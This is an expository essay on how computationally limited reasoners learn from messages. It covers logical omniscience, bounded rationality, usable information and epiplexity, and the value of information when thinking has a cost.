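# How Limited Reasoners Learn from Others

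## What a perfect reasoner and a limited one can learn from a message

People learn much of what they know from others, through reports, arguments and lessons, and by watching how others do things. Theories of rational belief mostly describe this for a learner with coherent probabilities and unlimited computing power, who immediately sees everything that follows from its beliefs. Such a learner can be ignorant only of facts about the world. Actual learners also fail to draw conclusions for which they have all the premises, forget things, attend to the wrong things, and never think of some possibilities.

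A limited reasoner is an agent with bounds on its computation, memory, attention or the set of hypotheses it can consider. Many researchers call it a bounded agent. It can learn from more kinds of message than an ideal reasoner can, but it often learns less from each.

Suppose someone sends both reasoners a six-hundred-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The ideal reasoner immediately knows the primes too, because they follow from the number by arithmetic, while the limited reasoner knows only the number. If a second message gives the primes, the ideal reasoner learns nothing new, but the limited one learns something it might not have found in a lifetime and can confirm with a single multiplication. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give this case as one reason for wanting a theory of limited reasoners, because people who study security need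 to model adversaries who cannot factor a large number.

### Why a proof tells an ideal reasoner nothing

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. An ideal reasoner's credences obey the axioms of probability, which Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, puts informally: no credence is negative, every necessary truth gets credence 1, and the credence that one or other of two mutually exclusive claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The usual picture behind the axioms is a space of possible worlds, each a complete way that things might be. The reasoner spreads a total weight of 1 over the worlds, and its credence in a claim is the weight of the worlds where the claim is true. On learning some evidence E, it strikes out the worlds where E is false and scales up the rest until they again sum to 1. This is conditioning, and Bayes' rule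 gives the new credence in any hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a driver has credence 0.2 that a bridge is closed. The local radio announces a closure with probability 0.9 if the bridge is closed and 0.05 if it is open. When the driver hears the announcement, their credence rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 0.82.

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, uses the same worlds without the weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, an agent knows a claim if it is true in every world that the agent considers possible. As Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) show in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, the agent then already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, because those consequences are true in all the same worlds. With K for "the agent knows", this definition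 makes (Kφ ∧ K(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kψ valid, and the agent also knows every logical truth. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience. It implies that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows all the theorems, which Parikh (2007) calls absurd in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, and it leaves unclear how anyone learns from deduction at all.

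The same problem arises for credences. Let T be a theorem. T is true in every world, so P(T) = 1 before any message arrives. Conditioning on T rules out no worlds, so P(H | T) = P(H) for every H. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci 2018) shows how odd this is as a demand on people. It would have been irrational to be less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, both before anyone had proved it and after Andrew Wiles first publicly presented a proof, which contained an error. It would also have been irrational for a mathematician to give different credences to the Axiom of Choice and Zorn's lemma before learning that they are equivalent.

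The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks an ideal reasoner is certain of a logical truth simply because its credences are coherent, not because it has read a proof or had a flash of insight. On this view, it has no train of thought that a teacher could shorten or correct. If someone sends it a proof, it can learn that the sender knows the proof or wants company, but it learns nothing about the theorem.

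Leonard Savage, who helped found the theory of subjective probability, considered a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he notes that the theory requires this person to compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox. The statistician I. J. Good suggested imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but keeps it secret. The bettor can then be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows, and bet accordingly. *Bounded Rationality* objects that this replaces a truth nobody can coherently doubt with a guess about another person. That may be good enough for a gambler, but it doesn't explain how working out the digit, or hearing it from someone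 else, changes a belief about π itself.

### Four limits and five kinds of message

Reasoners fall short of the ideal in several ways, and the remedies differ. The first limit is on computation. Christopher Cherniak, a philosopher, illustrated it with a person who holds only 140 logically independent beliefs and wants to know whether they are consistent. Comparing them two at a time takes 9,730 checks, but three or more beliefs can be inconsistent together even when every pair is consistent. A full truth table has 2^140 rows, a 43-digit number, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* (which mistakes the rows for pairs of beliefs) reports that a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them.

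People can hold less in memory, and attend to less at once, than most suppose. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven items, and later work lowered the figure to perhaps four. People can follow about four or five moving objects at once. The fourth limit is on which hypotheses a reasoner can think of at all. A detective with unlimited patience and a perfect memory may still never consider that the culprit is the suspect's twin brother. Halpern and Pucella describe a family of logics that treats this limit separately, as a matter of awareness. In these logics, an agent knows a claim only if it is aware of the claim and the claim is true in every world the agent considers possible.

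Messages also come in several kinds. An observation is a report of a fact about the world. The result of a computation, such as a proof or a pair of prime factors, is something that already followed from the information the receiver had. An opinion is the sender's own credence or verdict, a new idea introduces a concept or hypothesis, and a method is a procedure for getting further answers.

| Kind of message | Example | Ideal reasoner | Limited reasoner |
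|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The bridge is closed | Learns it, with all its consequences | Learns it, with some of its consequences |
| Result of computation | The prime factors of a given number | Learns nothing about the number | Can learn |
| Opinion | A colleague's credence in a claim | Can learn about facts | Can learn about facts and about logic |
| New idea | A hypothesis nobody had raised | Learns nothing: the hypothesis already has a credence | Can learn |
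| Method | Long division | Learns no answer it lacked | Can learn |

An ideal reasoner can learn from an opinion because the person who holds it may have seen evidence that the reasoner has not. No such evidence exists for a question of pure logic, so there the ideal reasoner learns only about the person who holds the opinion. For a limited reasoner, the same opinion may be a sign that somebody has worked out the answer. The entry for new ideas assumes that the ideal reasoner's space of worlds leaves nothing out. Without that assumption, conditioning would not supply new ideas either, because it can only rule out worlds already in the space.

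A reasoner with limited computation can learn from being told results and methods, and one that has considered only some of the possible hypotheses can learn from new ideas. Limits on memory and attention mostly reduce what a reasoner learns from any message, including plain observations, but they also make it possible to learn from reminders.

The logic of Klassen and others gives the clearest small model of what a perfect reasoner and a limited one can learn from a message.

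*[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The section continues here.]*

Klassen and colleagues offer a small formal model of what being told something does for a limited reasoner. They sort beliefs into levels by the effort needed to reach them, measured by how deeply the agent must nest its reasoning by cases. Suppose an agent believes that Ann or Ben is at home, and that if either is at home the light is on. At level zero, the agent does not yet believe that the light is on. It believes this at level one, after considering what follows if Ann is at home and what follows if she is not. If someone tells the agent that the light is on, it believes this at level zero immediately. Its implicit beliefs, meaning everything that follows from what it believes, do not change. An ideal reasoner has only implicit beliefs, so the same message would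 not change what it believes.

### Models of a limited reasoner

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, began the study of bounded rationality. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, replaces the search for the best option with a search for one that is good enough, a strategy now known as satisficing. A man selling his house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. He raises this aspiration level if good offers come easily. If they do not, he lowers it or looks for options he has not yet considered. Satisficing can greatly shorten a search. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 legal variations, but found in two positions that a player looking for a clearly won position need examine fewer than 100. He treats knowledge as limited as well as computing power, since the agent does not know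 how much effort further search would take or what it would bring. A neighbour's remark can therefore help by adding an option or by shifting the aspiration level. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that setting a sensible threshold may be as hard as optimising.

Resource-rational analysis, developed by the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, returns to optimising but applies it to mental procedures. Among the procedures a given brain could run, it looks for the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for the time and computation used. On this analysis, a person who estimates a quantity by starting from a handy number and adjusting it step by step will stop early when each step takes effort, because the effort saved outweighs the remaining error. The person need not solve the optimisation problem; the scientist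 solves it and compares the solution with behaviour. A scientist free to choose both the procedures and the penalties can make almost any mistake look rational, so the approach is most convincing where the penalties can be measured independently.

Game theorists have modelled limited reasoners as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the input. The number of states limits memory, so a machine with m states can carry forward at most log₂ m bits from all the messages it receives, however many there are. This can change behaviour, since a player with too few states to count the rounds of a long game cannot plan to betray the other player in the last round.

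In a fourth model, by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, agents choose among algorithms and lose utility for the resources their chosen algorithm uses. No computation is strictly out of reach, but Savage's gambler may rationally choose not to compute the digit of π.

### Whether the ideal is a standard for anyone

None of these models settles whether a limited reasoner who misses a consequence has done anything wrong. Smithies holds that the reasoner has fallen short of ideal rationality, though perhaps not of ordinary standards, which allow for human weakness. He quotes Richard Foley's objection that knowing every empirical fact would also be an ideal, yet nobody calls a person irrational for missing one. Smithies answers with the example of a deceiving demon. Someone the demon feeds false sights and sounds can be thoroughly mistaken about the world and still perfectly rational, but someone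 who believes contradictions because the demon makes them seem true is less than perfectly rational.

That argument works well for gross errors, but it is less clear that it extends to a theorem whose proof runs a thousand pages. To cover such theorems, defenders of the ideal can argue that a rational person must accept whatever follows by one application of a simple rule. Since every consequence in first-order logic follows by some chain of these steps, they can conclude that a perfectly rational person accepts them all. David Christensen illustrates the first premise with Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, yet fails to conclude that she is in danger.

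Dogramaci agrees about Kelly but denies that her case generalises, because she ought to care whether she is in danger, while most consequences of what people believe don't interest them. He follows Gilbert Harman's advice not to clutter the mind with such consequences. For example, nobody who believes that birds fly needs to infer that either birds fly or the moon is cheese. On his view, people are required to believe a consequence only if they have, or ought to have, an interest in it and it is either simple or recognised. This reply depends heavily on the notion of interest, because if an interest in a theorem carried over to every line of its proof, the problem of the chain of small steps would return.

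He also distinguishes two meanings of "ideal". A theory may idealise to make the work easier, as physics does when it ignores friction, but that doesn't show how anyone should think. Or it may describe a person who always obeys every norm of rationality. He argues that such a person could still have a slow mind and a poor memory, because "calculate faster" is not a norm of rationality.

Another objection is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an onlooker who has no duty to lift a ten-ton truck off an injured man because the onlooker cannot lift it. The principle is less certain when applied to belief. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argue that the justified attitude is the one that best fits a person's evidence, even if she cannot form it. For example, a mother may have overwhelming evidence of her son's guilt even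 if she cannot bring herself to believe in it.

The two camps differ on what a proof does for its reader. For Smithies, the reader had justification for believing the theorem all along, and following the proof only enables her to use it. Dogramaci builds on Ian Hacking's 1967 proposal that a person must be certain of a logical truth only once she knows that it is one, and he adds norms for revising credences as proofs come in. His account is more useful for the study of learning because it addresses the moment when the reader changes her mind. A defender of the ideal can accept all of it as a description of ordinary rationality and still hold that a better reasoner would not have needed the proof.

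## Measuring information by what the receiver can compute

An ideal reasoner learns nothing from the prime factors of a number it already has. By the standard measure of information, nobody else does either. Claude Shannon published that measure in 1948 as part of his theory of communication. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-eight chance carries 3. The entropy H(Y) of an uncertain quantity Y is the average over its outcomes, and no code can describe those outcomes in fewer bits on average. The mutual information between a message X and Y is the average drop in entropy that the message brings about:

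I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The driver in the previous section hears on the radio whether a bridge is closed. For the driver, the entropy is about 0.72 bits before the broadcast and averages 0.28 bits afterwards, so the broadcast carries about 0.44 bits about the bridge.

Now suppose someone applies a function t to the message before passing it on. The data processing inequality states that

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

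The data processing inequality holds because a receiver who has X could apply t without help, so they can't be worse off than one who has only t(X). Communication engineers find the inequality useful because it limits how much information anyone can get through a noisy channel, however clever the processing. But it also implies that decrypting a message, factoring a number or working out a proof adds no information.

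Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use RSA encryption to show that mutual information ignores limits on what a reader can compute. Anyone who could factor large numbers could break RSA, so a reader with unlimited computation and the public key can decrypt the encrypted text or encrypt the plain text. The two texts therefore have the same mutual information with anything the reader might want to know, such as whether a letter contains an order to attack. But a reader who cannot break the cipher can learn practically nothing about the order from the encrypted text, even though they could get the answer from the plain text.

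The problem also arises when nothing is secret. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by learning only from games against itself. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, so by Shannon's measure the trained network contains little or no information beyond them. The same is true under Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Yet the network takes up megabytes, and someone who has only the rules and the algorithm needs thousands of hours of processor time to produce it.

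### Counting only usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited receiver with one who must choose from a fixed set of models, written V. Each model f takes a message x, or an empty message ∅, and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The V-entropy of Y is the lowest average surprise the receiver can reach with any of these models:

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

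H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

Here "inf" means the lowest value the models can approach, and E is the average over cases. The V-information from X to Y is the difference between the two:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian spread, it is the amount of variance a linear regression explains.

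A small example shows how far the two measures can differ. Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The receiver can use only logistic regression, a model in which the log-odds of Y = 1 equal c + uA + vB. With no message, its best prediction gives Y = 1 a probability of one half, so H_V(Y) = 1 bit.

Suppose the receiver now gets both A and B, and let z₀₀, z₀₁, z₁₀ and z₁₁ be the log-odds it assigns in the four cases. Whatever the weights, z₀₀ + z₁₁ = z₀₁ + z₁₀. Good predictions would need both terms on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, which is impossible because the two sums are equal. Since the loss is a convex function of the log-odds, its average over the four cases is lowest when all four log-odds are zero. The receiver's best prediction is again a probability of one half, so the two bits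 give it no usable information about Y, even though they determine Y completely.

If a sender computes the exclusive-or of A and B and sends it as a single bit Z, the receiver can set its log-odds to k(2Z − 1). As k grows, the loss shrinks towards zero, so Z carries 1 usable bit. The sender could instead send the product A × B as a hint. The product alone carries only 0.31 bits about Y, but together with A and B it is enough to determine Y, because the exclusive-or equals A + B − 2AB, which is linear in A, B and AB.

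| What the receiver has | Shannon information about Y | Usable by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A and B | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The exclusive-or | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A × B | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |
| A, B and A × B | 1 bit | 1 bit |

We can measure what a message adds to a receiver's existing knowledge by comparing the V-entropy with and without the message. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define this conditional usable information as I_V(Z → Y | W) = H_V(Y | W) − H_V(Y | Z, W), where Z is the message and W is what the receiver already has. If W is the two original bits, the hint and the full answer each add 1 bit of usable information, though neither adds any Shannon information.

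Xu and colleagues present such cases as violations of the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data Checklist* that there is no violation, since processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about words, because Shannon's inequality holds for mutual information but the corresponding claim about V-information does not always hold.

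V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information when the data have many dimensions, because researchers can train models from V and measure their losses. Xu and colleagues estimated it for 20-frame videos of moving digits. In one version the digits moved deterministically, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, which therefore could not be used to work out their order. With V-information, using one kind of image model as the receiver, they could still recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

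### Why a message can never do harm, by assumption

The set V has to meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If any model in V can output a distribution P, then V must also contain a model that outputs P for every message and when there is no message. Logistic regression meets the condition because the receiver can set the weights on its inputs to zero. Since the receiver can always make the same prediction with the message as without it, H_V(Y | X) cannot exceed H_V(Y), so V-information is never negative.

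The guarantee covers only the average over many messages. For a single message x and outcome y, the pointwise V-information compares the probabilities that the best model gives to y with and without the message. It can be negative. If the radio wrongly announces that the bridge is closed, the driver's credence that it is open falls from 0.8 to 0.18, a loss of about 2.1 bits. The broadcasts still help on average because wrong announcements are rare.

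Optional ignorance is a strong assumption about real receivers. It excludes a juror who cannot disregard a remark struck from the record, or a reader confused by an irrelevant detail. It also assumes that the receiver knows how reliable the source is, since the best model in V is the best for the actual joint distribution of messages and facts. Someone who trusts a poor source too much can do worse on average after listening to it.

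Since V-information depends on the receiver, changes to a text can make it more informative for one reader and not for another. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for such changes in more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They had one language model decide which products to select, then trained a second to predict those decisions with and without the text of the listing. After the release of ChatGPT, the text carried 0.143 bits more usable information about the decisions, over 40 per cent of the largest possible rise. A study with human readers found little or no change in how informative the listings were to them. The data are observational, so they can't show whether sellers wrote for machines on purpose or copied listings that happened to sell well.

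### One-way functions and the order of learning

X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X, so mutual information is symmetric, but V-information can be asymmetric. A one-way function can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, but no polynomial-time algorithm can invert it on more than a negligible fraction of inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. If h is one-way and V contains all polynomial-time models, then I_V(X → h(X)) is much larger than I_V(h(X) → X). Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on their existence.

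For a limited receiver, the order of two messages can matter. Finzi and colleagues consider a one-way function f that permutes the strings of n bits. If the receiver gets a random string X and then f(X), the total surprise is about n bits, all from X, because f(X) is easy to compute from X. In the reverse order, f(X) also carries about n bits of surprise, but X is still surprising afterwards. If a fast model, given f(X), assigned the correct X an average probability of q, then drawing a guess from the model would invert f with success rate q. Because f is one-way, q must fall below 1/nᶜ for every constant c when n is large enough, so X adds at least c log₂ n bits of surprise.

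An ideal reasoner has coherent credences, which satisfy P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y), the identity behind Bayes' rule. The paper shows that a fast model that predicts well in the easy direction must violate this identity for at least some inputs, by a factor that grows with n. The model's credence in the pair then depends on which member it considers first.

### Separating structure from noise

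Entropy, even when limited to what a receiver can compute, measures how unpredictable something is, not how much there is to learn from it. A page of random digits is hard to predict, but a reader learns nothing from it. The same reader can learn a great deal from a page of a good textbook, even though it may be easier to predict.

Finzi and colleagues separate structure from noise with a two-part code. The sender transmits a program that assigns probabilities to possible data, then the data in a code based on those probabilities. A longer program is worth sending only if it shortens the encoded data by more than it lengthens the program. For example, a million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten would take a million bits under a program that assigns heads and tails equal probability. A slightly longer program that includes the bias reduces this to about 469,000 bits. The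 extra program text that describes the bias is structure, and the 469,000 bits are noise.

The receiver's computing budget enters as a limit on the program. Within T(n) steps for data of n bits, the program must be able both to draw a sample and to calculate the probability of any given string. Among all such programs, let P* be the one with the lowest total

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The epiplexity of X is S_T(X) = |P*|, the structure that an observer with this budget can extract. The time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the part that stays unpredictable for that observer. Uniformly random bits have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes their distribution. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

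Pseudorandom generators show how much the budget matters. Such a generator G takes a random seed of k bits and stretches it deterministically into n bits that no fast test can tell from truly random ones, except with a negligible advantage ε. Since the output depends only on the seed, its Shannon entropy is k. For any observer limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that

n − 2 − nε < H(G) ≤ n + c

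S(G) ≤ c + nε

where H(G) and S(G) are the time-bounded entropy and epiplexity of the output, and c is a constant. With a seed of 256 bits and an output of a million, Shannon's measure gives 256 bits, while a limited observer faces close to a million bits of apparent noise with almost nothing in it to learn.

The proof turns any successful predictor into a test. Suppose a fast model gave many outputs of the generator a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁾, which is 2ᵗ times what each would get by chance. Probabilities add up to 1, so the model can give at most a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of all strings a probability that high. A test could then distinguish the generator from true randomness by checking the probability the model gives each string. Since no fast test can do this, the model saves at most a bit or two on average, apart from the term in ε. The total length of the two-part code is never more than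 about n bits, which leaves almost no room for a longer program.

G is a short program that can draw samples quickly, but calculating the probability of a given string may take much longer. An observer would have to find which seeds produce the string, and that may mean trying all 2ᵏ of them.

By Shannon's measure, a message of k bits can remove at most k bits of uncertainty. But if a sender reveals the seed, a limited receiver can compute the entire output, which removes nearly n bits of time-bounded entropy. A short message can therefore answer a very large number of questions that the receiver could not have answered alone.

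### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks and ask how many bits it takes to describe a trained one. They describe the network by the training run that produced it, because listing all its weights would greatly overstate the number of bits needed, especially for a large network that has seen little data.

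The simpler of their two methods records how badly the network predicts each piece of data just before training on it. It then subtracts the loss that the finished network has on the same data and adds up the differences:

|P| ≈ Σᵢ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ))

Here Zᵢ is the i-th piece of data, Pᵢ is the network before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the network at the end. On a graph of loss against training, this quantity is the area between the curve and its final level. Random data leave the curve flat, and very simple data make it drop at once, so both give a small area. A long, steady decline gives a large one. The method is only a heuristic, because it doesn't yield an actual code for the network alone.

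The second method does, by training a student network on data that a teacher network generates, a form of distillation. It counts the bits needed at each step to send a sample from the teacher to someone who already has the student, which is roughly the divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. This takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler first method. The first method's estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank similar datasets in much the same way.

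Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on cellular automata, rows of 0s and 1s in which a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens for each rule. The rules are almost equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. Under rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, the models soon predicted perfectly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, the entropy was at its maximum, and there was no measurable structure. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the models extracted much of the structure, though some noise remained.

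They also compared text, chess games and small images at a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The images held the most information in total but the least structure, and over 99 per cent of their information was unpredictable detail in the pixels. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess, but even in text, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the total information.

An observer with less computing power may need to learn more concepts to predict the same thing. The cellular automaton Rule 54, for example, produces moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and a model that cannot simulate every step has to learn about these patterns to predict the outcome. Finzi and colleagues found that, past a certain compute budget, a model able to work through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule itself. The measured epiplexity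 dropped sharply at the same point.

A receiver can also learn structure that the process that generated the data never used. In another experiment, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols from a random table of transition probabilities between eight symbols. The model received this table with some columns missing. To predict well, it had to read the remaining entries and infer the missing ones from the sequence. It learned to do both, and epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was. The program had the full table, so it never needed to infer anything. Similarly, a novelist can decide who the murderer is before writing, while a reader has to work it out from the clues.

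### The cost of finding the model

V-information assumes that the receiver already uses the best model in its class. For a student in her first week of statistics, it therefore counts everything that the best-trained user of the same methods could extract from a message. In practice, researchers train a model and hope that it comes close to the best one. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a neural network is not guaranteed to find the best model, so published figures are estimates.

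The assumption also causes trouble for single facts. Let Y be the prime factors of one six-hundred-digit number. If V contains a model that always outputs those primes, then H_V(Y) = 0, and telling the receiver the factors counts as giving it no information. To avoid this, one has to treat the number as a random draw from many, so that no model can have the answer built in. The two-part code handles the case better because it counts the length of the program, including any primes stored in it.

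Finzi and colleagues criticise V-entropy for limiting the time needed to use a model but not the time needed to find it. They say their own bound covers both, but it only partly does. Their formal definition uses the best program that runs within the budget, however hard that program was to find. Their estimates count the operations needed to repeat the training run, but not those needed to train the teacher or to do the many other runs that choose the network's size and settings. For a limited reasoner, that search may be most of the work, and it is often the part that someone else's help would save.

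The theory also guarantees much less structure than the experiments suggest. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that there are data whose epiplexity for polynomial-time observers grows at least in proportion to log n. The proof considers a large family of pseudorandom functions, each with its own secret key, and shows by counting programs that for some key, no very short program models the data well. For a key of m bits, the cryptographic assumption rules out all of the programs of length up to log₂ m, since there are only about m of them, but the number of longer programs soon becomes too large for the assumption to exclude them all. The proof doesn't produce an example of such data.

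Doubling the length of the data adds only a constant amount to this lower bound. In the estimates for large text datasets, doubling the data multiplies epiplexity by about 1.6 when computing power is plentiful. This figure comes from fitted curves of how loss falls with more data and larger networks, so it could be wrong if the curves stop holding or if there is a much shorter program that nobody has found.

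Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the structure is useful to the receiver. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. The second format is harder to predict and gave higher epiplexity. After further training, models trained on it were clearly more accurate at judging which side stood better, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

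## What a message is worth when thinking has a cost

A receiver can learn a lot of structure from a message that doesn't help with the decision they face. Decision theorists measure the worth of a message by how much it improves the receiver's choices. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) describes an investor who can buy either a bond or a stock. The bond always pays 1. The stock pays 3 in a good state of the world, which has probability 2/3, and loses 4 in a bad one. On average the stock pays 2/3, so the investor buys the bond.

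If someone first reveals the state, the investor buys the stock in the good state and the bond in the bad one. Before learning the state, the investor's expected utility is (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 1 = 7/3. The value of the information is the rise in expected utility, 7/3 − 1 = 4/3. All of this gain comes from the good state, because in the bad state the investor buys the bond, as they would have without the information.

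In 1967 I. J. Good, the statistician who suggested the accomplice with the digit of π, proved that this value is never negative for an ideal reasoner if the information is free. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. With e for the possible messages and a for the available actions, Good's theorem is

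Σₑ P(e) maxₐ E[u(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a)]

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each message, while on the right they pick one action for all cases. The left side can't be lower, because the agent could still pick the same action after every message. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise national income and can set a separate tax regime for each state. It can't do worse than with a single national regime, since it could use that regime everywhere. The two sides are equal only if some action is best whatever the message.

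Information is "free" in the theorem's sense if the reasoner gives up nothing for it, not even time or other opportunities. A limited reasoner rarely gets such information, because reading and thinking take time. But the theorem can fail for limited reasoners even when information is free.

### How free information can do harm

Good's proof assumes that the receiver conditions on everything they learn, including the fact that they received this message rather than another. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) studies people who take messages at face value. Suppose that exactly one of A, B and C is true, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. A bet wins 1 if B is true and loses 1 otherwise. Someone who knows only this will decline the bet, because B is probably false.

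Suppose this person hears only true messages. They hear that C is false if A is true, that A is false if C is true, and both if B is true. Someone who hears only that C is false, and takes it at face value, gives B a probability of 3/5 and bets. They bet in all three cases and lose 1/7 on average. An ideal reasoner who heard only that C is false would notice that the other message had not come and infer that A is true.

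Geanakoplos proves that more information is certain not to lower a receiver's expected payoff, whatever the decision, exactly when the receiver meets three conditions. First, they never rule out the truth. Second, if they know something, they would also know it in every state they consider possible. Third, the sets of possibilities they can be left with are nested, meaning that any two either don't overlap or one contains the other. The bettor fails the third condition because {A, B} and {B, C} overlap only in part. Someone who believes a theorem on seeing a proof, but concludes nothing when no proof turns up, meets all three, so proofs can't make them worse off on average even though they reason imperfectly.

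The receiver must also be certain beforehand that they will condition on the message. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that few people should be certain of this, and that without this certainty an agent who maximises expected utility may have to refuse free information. In one of his examples, a bettor can win $1 or lose $2 on either of two horses that seem equally likely to win, so they don't bet. A weather report would make one horse 3/4 likely to win, and a bet on that horse would gain 25 cents on average. But a bettor who drew the opposite conclusion from the report would back the other horse and lose $1.25 on average. If the bettor thinks the chance of this mistake is more than one in six, they do better not to hear the report. They can't protect themselves by planning to hear it and not bet, because the same mistake would make the bad bet look good.

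Ahmed and Salow find a further failure that comes from the limits of perception. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions, and can tell its position only to within one either way. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of these are even. A viewer who treats the three as equally likely will therefore pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the position is even, and will lose. When the position is even, the same viewer will turn down a winning ticket, so a viewer who knows all this in advance should not look. This result depends on how the viewer weighs the three positions. If the glance left them more than 60 per cent confident of the middle one, which is the true one, they would buy the ticket only when it wins, and would gain by looking.

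Information can reduce welfare for reasons unrelated to limited reasoning. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), for example, credits Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that this can happen because of how other people respond when someone acquires information.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

None of these cases accounts for the effort of thinking. Halpern and Pass include it by having the agent choose an algorithm, which then determines the action. They begin with a person asked whether a given number is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. An ideal reasoner would always answer, but most people would pass on all but the simplest numbers.

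In the model, the agent picks a Turing machine M, a standard mathematical stand-in for a computer program. The machine takes the agent's initial information t as input, here the number to test. The state of the world is s. An output function O(M, s, t) gives the action the machine produces, and a complexity function C(M, s, t) gives its cost, which may stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or the difficulty of thinking of it. The expected utility of choosing M is

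E[u_M] = Σ P(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

where the sum runs over all states and inputs.

Both functions depend on the state because the agent may not know what a program will output or how long it will run. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, explain why the model needs this uncertainty. For any particular number, the optimal program just prints "prime" or "not prime" and halts, but the agent doesn't know which of the two programs is optimal. An ideal reasoner would know, so to represent the agent's uncertainty the model includes states where a composite number counts as prime, or where a program halts sooner than it really does. Philosophers call these states impossible worlds.

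The value of a message then has almost the same definition as before. Let q be what the message reveals. The value of computational information is

E[ sup_M E[u_M | q] ] − sup_M E[u_M]

Here "sup" is the highest value the available programs can reach or approach, since there may be infinitely many programs and no best one. The agent picks a program after learning q in the first term and without learning q in the second.

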